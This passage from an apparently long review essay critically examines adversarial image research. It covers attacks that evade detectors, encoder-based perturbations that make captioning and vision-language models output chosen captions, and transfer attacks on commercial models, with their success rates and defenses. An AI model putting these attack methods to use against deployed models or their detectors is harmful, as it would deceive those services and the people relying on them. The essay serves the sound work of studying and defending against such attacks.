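Sipper's group later built detectors, which flag suspicious inputs without changing the classifier. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) first trained detectors that caught ordinary gradient attacks perfectly, then attacked the detector and the classifier together. With the detectors set to flag 5 percent of harmless images by mistake, 84 to 99 percent of these combined attacks succeeded on average. After the group retrained the detectors on such attacks, a method they call RADAR, the average fell to 2 percent or less. The tests used an ε of 16 and only 50 ImageNet categories, and one of the two test attacks was also used in retraining. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) trained small contrastive auxiliary networks on a classifier's internal signals, using only harmless images.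 Adding these networks to an existing detector raised its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, from 77.9 to 85.8 against AutoAttack at an ε of 8. Flagging every image would score about 67 if half were adversarial. Mizrahi and colleagues picked the best threshold for each test and didn't try attackers who knew about the detector, although such attacks had defeated the earlier detectors before retraining. Neither paper tests QuEry Attack.

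### Do networks and people use different features?

At the end of the QuEry Attack paper, Lapid and colleagues argue that because people can barely distinguish the altered images from the originals, neural networks clearly work quite differently from humans, "capturing entirely different features". Sipper's popular essay *Evolutionary Adversarial Attacks on Deep Networks*, published by Towards AI, opens with the more modest point that a barely detectable change can make a network misclassify an image.

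The attacks don't establish the stronger claim that people and networks use none of the same features to recognize images. Both could recognize a cat by its ears and fur, while the network also reacted to faint stripes that the person ignored. Fooling the network would reveal only this extra sensitivity.

In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper, Lapid and Tal Golan tested whether adversarially trained classifiers sort images into categories as people do. They evolved new images on which two classifiers disagreed, rather than adding faint perturbations to photographs, and asked people which classifier was right.

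They made the images with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, searched over 130 of these numbers. Of these, 128 controlled the picture's general appearance and two controlled the mix of two categories, such as lion and race car. In each generation, the method drew 22 candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scored them, and shifted and reshaped the distribution toward the better ones. A candidate scored well if one classifier assigned high confidence to lion and the other to race car. Like QuEry Attack, the search needed only the classifiers' outputs.

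Four robust classifiers formed six pairs. With eight categories and three images for each combination, this produced 1,008 images. Sixty participants each judged 168 images, choosing between the two categories and rating their confidence, so each image received ten judgments.

The four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of judgments about images designed to make the classifiers disagree. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. This gap is partly a product of the design, which largely fixes the classifiers' average however humanlike they are. If one classifier labels an image "lion", its partner labels it "race car", and the participant must choose one of the two, exactly one classifier agrees with the participant. Each pair therefore averages 50 percent, and so do the four classifiers together.

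An individual classifier could still have scored higher while its partners scored lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored between 85.5 and 87.9 percent. With real participants, none of the four classifiers came out clearly ahead. This result can't show how close the four as a group are to people, because four equally good classifiers and four equally bad ones would all score about 50 percent.

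The average score is also fixed at 50 percent for the images on which all ten participants agreed. The four classifiers scored between 45.3 and 54.5 percent on these images, which Reznik and colleagues present as evidence that ambiguous pictures don't explain the mismatch. The images do show that a robust classifier can be confidently wrong about a picture that people find easy, since one of the two classifiers must be wrong each time.

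The more informative comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making or choosing the images, so their average was not fixed at 50 percent. They agreed with individual participants on 67.3 percent of judgments on average, with individual models ranging from 60.7 to 73.2 percent. Participants agreed with one another on 81.3 percent. More robust models didn't agree with people noticeably more often than less robust ones.

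These results are evidence against "entirely different features", because models with nothing in common with human vision should have scored near 50 percent. They support a real difference, but 14 percentage points may overstate it for ordinary pictures, because Reznik and colleagues chose images on which robust classifiers disagree, and the 17 models probably share some weaknesses. The study also includes no undefended classifier like those in most of the 2022 tests, so we can't tell from it whether adversarial training made the models more or less similar to people.

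Other research that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests that making classifiers robust brings them closer to human perception. In a 2020 study of handwritten digits and small photographs, Golan and two co-workers made images on which a robust and an ordinary classifier disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one. Other researchers have designed images to change a robust network's response and found that these images also changed what people reported seeing, or altered activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. A 2026 study found that adversarially trained networks were better than ordinary ones for designing images that control such activity.

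Reznik and colleagues reconcile the findings by noting that adversarial training rewards a model for stable answers on images close to real photographs, but gives no direct guidance on where to draw the boundary between, for example, a lion and a race car in stranger images. A model can therefore be sensitive to some of the same changes as people and still draw many category boundaries in different places. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, and it is considerably weaker than the 2022 claim.

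### Why adversarial examples exist

A network might also be easy to fool even if it used much the same features as people. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the cause is how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps do little harm with most images, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many. In an invented example, 80 irrelevant features that each add 0.01 to the signal for "dog" would together add 0.8, perhaps enough to change the label.

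Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In ResNet-18, a full-size image classifier, they could only measure superposition indirectly. They trained a second network to break the classifier's internal signals into separate features and then rebuild the signals from them. It rebuilt them more accurately for more robust versions of the classifier, as expected if those versions' features overlapped less.

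An earlier finding, published by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, gives more support to Sipper's side. They altered images so that a network would put them in the wrong category, labelled them with that category, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified unaltered images correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns useful for recognizing objects, even though people don't notice them. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can explain this too, because an attack activates overlapping combinations of useful features. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to reduce superposition directly in a full-size network and see whether the network became harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis don't know of a way to do that yet.

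## The captioning attack and its trial on a hosted model

In *I See Dead People*, Lapid and Sipper attack the image encoder of a captioning model with projected gradient descent, a standard gradient attack, whereas QuEry Attack is evolutionary and gradient-free. They run the full model only after they have built an image, to read the caption. They presented the paper at a workshop of the ECML PKDD machine-learning conference in September 2023, and Springer published it in the workshop proceedings in 2025.

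### Why the attack goes through the encoder

For a classifier, a single number, the margin, shows whether an attack has succeeded. A captioning model writes a sentence word by word instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and many sentences fit the same picture. An attacker who makes one correct caption less likely may only get a paraphrase, such as "a puppy on a lawn" instead of "a dog lying on grass".

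Lapid and Sipper avoid this problem by leaving the text out of the attack. The decoder receives only the encoder's output, a long list of numbers called an embedding. If an altered photograph of a dog had exactly the same embedding as a photograph of a truck, the decoder would describe a truck. The attacker doesn't need to know how the decoder works, and computing gradients through the encoder alone saves time and memory.

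This reasoning is certain to hold only for an exact match. If the match is rough, or the embedding has only moved away from the original, the decoder might still write a correct caption. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the encoder is enough in practice.

### The objective

The attack compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

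CS(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. With f as the encoder, x as the original image and x̂ as the altered one, the attacker minimizes one of two losses:

untargeted: CS(f(x), f(x̂)) + λ‖x − x̂‖₂

targeted: 1 − CS(f(x_target), f(x̂)) + λ‖x − x̂‖₂

The untargeted loss rewards an embedding that differs from the original image's, and the targeted loss rewards one similar to a chosen target image's. Both also penalize the Euclidean distance, with weight λ = 0.1, and the usual limit ε applies.

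Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the original photograph's was (4, 3). Its similarity to itself is 1, so the untargeted loss starts at 1. If a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 5 moves the embedding to (−3, 4), the similarity drops to 0 and the penalty is 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. For the targeted attack, suppose the target picture's embedding is (0, 5). The original's similarity to it is 0.6, so the loss starts at 0.4. A perturbation of length 1 that moves the embedding to (3, 4) raises the similarity to 0.8 and lowers the loss to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the same move required a perturbation of length 3, the loss would be 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 for the unaltered photograph.

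In each round, the attacker takes one gradient step and trims any change beyond ε. Lapid and Sipper use Adam, an optimizer that sets each value's step size from its recent gradients. They divide the learning rate, which scales all the steps, by 10 whenever progress stalls for 30 rounds.

### Results on 1,000 photographs

Lapid and Sipper attacked ViT-GPT2, which joins a vision transformer to the language model GPT-2. They describe it as the most-used image-to-text model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts public AI models. They took test images from Flickr30k, which has 31,783 photographs with five human captions each. Because ViT-GPT2 sometimes described things that weren't there, they compared its captions with the human ones using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They kept only photographs where the similarity was at least 0.7, then picked 1,000 of them at random.

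One featured example is Grant Wood's painting *American Gothic*. The model captioned the original "A man and a woman posing for a picture" and the altered copy "A table with a bunch of stuffed animals on top of it".

They used a CLIP score to measure how well the captions fitted each of the 1,000 photographs. A lower score means a worse fit. The table gives the average scores before and after the attack, with ε as a fraction of the full pixel range.

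| ε | Untargeted, before | Untargeted, after | Targeted, before | Targeted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.166 | 0.261 | 0.161 |
| 0.1 | 0.314 | 0.155 | 0.329 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.279 | 0.182 | 0.301 | 0.228 |
| 0.3 | 0.364 | 0.189 | 0.286 | 0.134 |

The score falls in every row, so the attack clearly damaged the captions. The extent of the damage is harder to tell because the "before" scores range from 0.261 to 0.364, although ε can't affect an unattacked image. Drawing a new sample for each row wouldn't explain this range, because the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.03 and the average of 1,000 random images should therefore vary by only about 0.001. Something else must have differed between the rows, and it may have affected the "after" scores too. The largest fall, 0.175 for the untargeted attack at an ε of 0.3, is due in large part to an unusually high "before"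 score.

Raising ε didn't reliably lower the scores. Lapid and Sipper suggest that large perturbations look unnatural and make the model "more cautious in assigning incorrect descriptions". But the lowest score in the table, 0.134, comes from the targeted attack at the largest ε.

The distance penalty may be a better explanation. Cosine similarity can fall by at most 2, so a perturbation longer than 20 always gives a worse loss than the original image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a perturbation of length 20 changes them by a root mean square of about 0.05. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the attack used the formula as printed, a larger ε would have allowed bigger changes to individual values but hardly any more change overall.

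On the same scale, an ε of 0.3 is about 77 steps out of 255, which makes it doubtful that the perturbations are "imperceptible", as Lapid and Sipper call them. Even 0.05 is about 13 steps, twice the smallest ε in the QuEry Attack tests. Their example photographs use 0.05, and they didn't ask human observers whether they could see the changes.

The targeted scores have a further weakness, because they compare the new caption with the image rather than with the target. A low score means that the caption no longer fits the image, but a random caption would also score low. Lapid and Sipper write that the model often produced the exact target caption, and they print examples, but they don't report how often this happened. They also don't give a success rate for either version or test any rival attack or defense.

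### The hosted copy

Lapid and Sipper also submitted altered images to Hugging Face's inference API, a service that runs public models on the company's computers. They report that the images "succeeded completely in fooling the deployed model" and got the same captions as on their own copy of the model. They print a few pairs but don't say how many images they tried.

The hosted model was the same public ViT-GPT2 the researchers had attacked locally, but they didn't know how Hugging Face had set it up or whether it had compressed the weights to save memory. The trial therefore shows that the perturbations survived an ordinary deployment. It also illustrates a risk of reusing public encoders. If a company keeps its decoder secret but uses an encoder anyone can download, attackers can prepare their images locally without sending the company's model any suspicious queries.

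The trial didn't cover a service whose encoder the attacker doesn't know, or one whose owner has trained a public encoder further.

### A retest with the right and the wrong encoder

In 2024, Zeng, Wang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on ViT-GPT2 in *Ask, Attend, Attack* and measured how similar the new caption was to the target caption, which Lapid and Sipper had not done. Identical captions score 1 on this scale, but unrelated ones also score fairly high. Average similarity to the target was 0.64 for captions of unaltered images and 0.82 for those of attacked images, so the attack moved captions toward the target, though usually not all the way. The perturbations were large, changing each pixel value by 25 steps on average.

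Zeng and colleagues then made the images with CLIP's encoder instead of ViT-GPT2's, as an attacker who didn't know the right encoder might. The similarity fell to 0.64, the same as with no attack.

They also criticize the method for what they call semantic loss. To target a particular sentence, the attacker generates a picture of it and then imitates the picture's embedding, but the captioning model may describe some other aspect of that picture. When their target sentence was about a man looking at a cell phone in a mirror, the altered image got a caption that fit the generated picture well but missed the point of the sentence.

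Their own attack uses differential evolution, compares captions directly, and needs only the model's final text. It reached a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the gradient attack, but took 151 seconds for one image, while the gradient attack took 29. However, it builds its target sentence from words that the model already produces for slightly altered copies of the photograph. With random words as the target, its score dropped to 0.80, so much of its lead came from choosing sentences that the model could easily be made to produce.

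### Encoder attacks on larger models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images as well as captioning them, usually have the same two-part design with a far larger decoder. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked three of them through the encoder alone, again by minimizing cosine similarity. At an ε of only 4, their average CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 104.8 to 5.8. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, the attack lowered the score to 7.1 using cosine similarity, but only to 39.6 using Euclidean distance between embeddings. This supports Lapid and Sipper's choice of cosine similarity.

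Mei and colleagues also tried adversarially trained encoders, which the 2023 paper did not. At an ε of 8, LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder scored 3.7 under attack. With a robust encoder called FARE, it scored 48.6, compared with 102.4 on unaltered images. But images made against FARE did more damage to models with other encoders than images made against ordinary CLIP did. At an ε of 16, the FARE images cut MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 8.9, while the CLIP images cut it to 55.2. Mei and colleagues suggest that a robust encoder forces the attacker to find changes that matter to many models. The FARE images had less effect on Qwen-VL, lowering its score from 138.5 to 101.4.

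In August 2026, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), from the French technology company Thales, reported success rates for a very similar attack. It tested four small open models with three of the ε values from the 2023 paper, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and used another language model to judge whether the descriptions had changed. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93 percent of the time, even at 0.05. For targeted attacks, which used randomly paired pictures, success rates ranged from about 2 percent on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47 percent on Granite-Vision. Making a model describe the wrong thing is therefore much easier than making it describe one particular thing, a difference the 2023 CLIP scores couldn't show.

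On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Zini and colleagues made an adversarial image in about 100 seconds by optimizing through the encoder, whereas more than 20 minutes of optimizing through the whole model produced none.

A large decoder might correct some of the encoder's errors. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." at an ε of 16. They attacked the encoder first and then refined the perturbation through the whole model. The model produced the word for only 38 images. They found that the decoder strengthened the coconut signal in those cases and suppressed it in the resistant ones. They concluded that robustness lies mainly in the decoder.

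Arokiaraj and colleagues' own grouping of the images makes this less certain. They called 153 images resistant because the encoder stage hadn't reached its goal, so the decoder wasn't the only obstacle. Of the 47 images where that stage succeeded, 38 produced the word. They also report that, once the model has written "A", "coconut" ranks 3,488th among possible next words for every photograph, attacked or not. Because the rank never changes with the picture, it may be a measurement error rather than a property of the model.

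### When the encoder is unknown

An attacker without the victim's encoder can alter an image using a public one and hope that the result also fools the victim. Xie, Bie and colleagues take this approach in *Chain of Attack*, a 2025 conference paper. They don't discuss Lapid and Sipper's attack, but they test a similar one called MF-ii, which moves an image's CLIP embedding toward that of a target picture. Their own method also uses text, and captions the altered image again at every step to guide the next step. At an ε of 8, they report that their method had a targeted success rate of 98.4 percent on the captioning model ViECap, compared with 76.6 percent for MF-ii, but only 12.3 percent on the larger LLaVA-13B.

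The LLaVA success rate overstates how often the attack produced the target caption. It is an average score, and Xie and colleagues give half a point when the new caption matches neither the original nor the target. They also report that 24.3 percent of attacks on LLaVA-13B fooled the model, whether or not the new caption matched the target. Together, the two figures imply that only about 0.3 percent of the captions matched the target. Xie and colleagues argue that a rise in CLIP score doesn't show whether an attack worked, an objection that also applies to the 2023 results.

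Chain of Attack did no better on commercial models. Jia, Qin and colleagues tested it on six of them in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), and it reached the target about 0.1 percent of the time. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the attack's poor transfer to its reliance on a single lightweight model.

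Jia and colleagues instead make the perturbed image match the target picture in five public encoders at once. They compare clusters of image patches as well as whole-image embeddings, and vary the brightness and colour during the attack so that the perturbation doesn't depend on features specific to one encoder. In August 2026 they tested 1,000 image pairs on each of five recent commercial models at an ε of 16. The targeted attack succeeded 66.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 55.7 percent on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 75.6 percent on Claude Opus 5. Attackers can therefore often do without the victim's encoder, which Lapid and Sipper's method required, but they need a more elaborate attack.

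In a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5 to 80.3 percent. The best of six simple defenses, a neural network that tries to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7 percent.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the similarity between the model's captions for the altered image and the target picture, and counted a score of 0.5 or higher as success, which roughly means that the main subject matches. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports success rates of only 3.3 to 15.0 percent on commercial models for a different attack with a threshold of 0.9.
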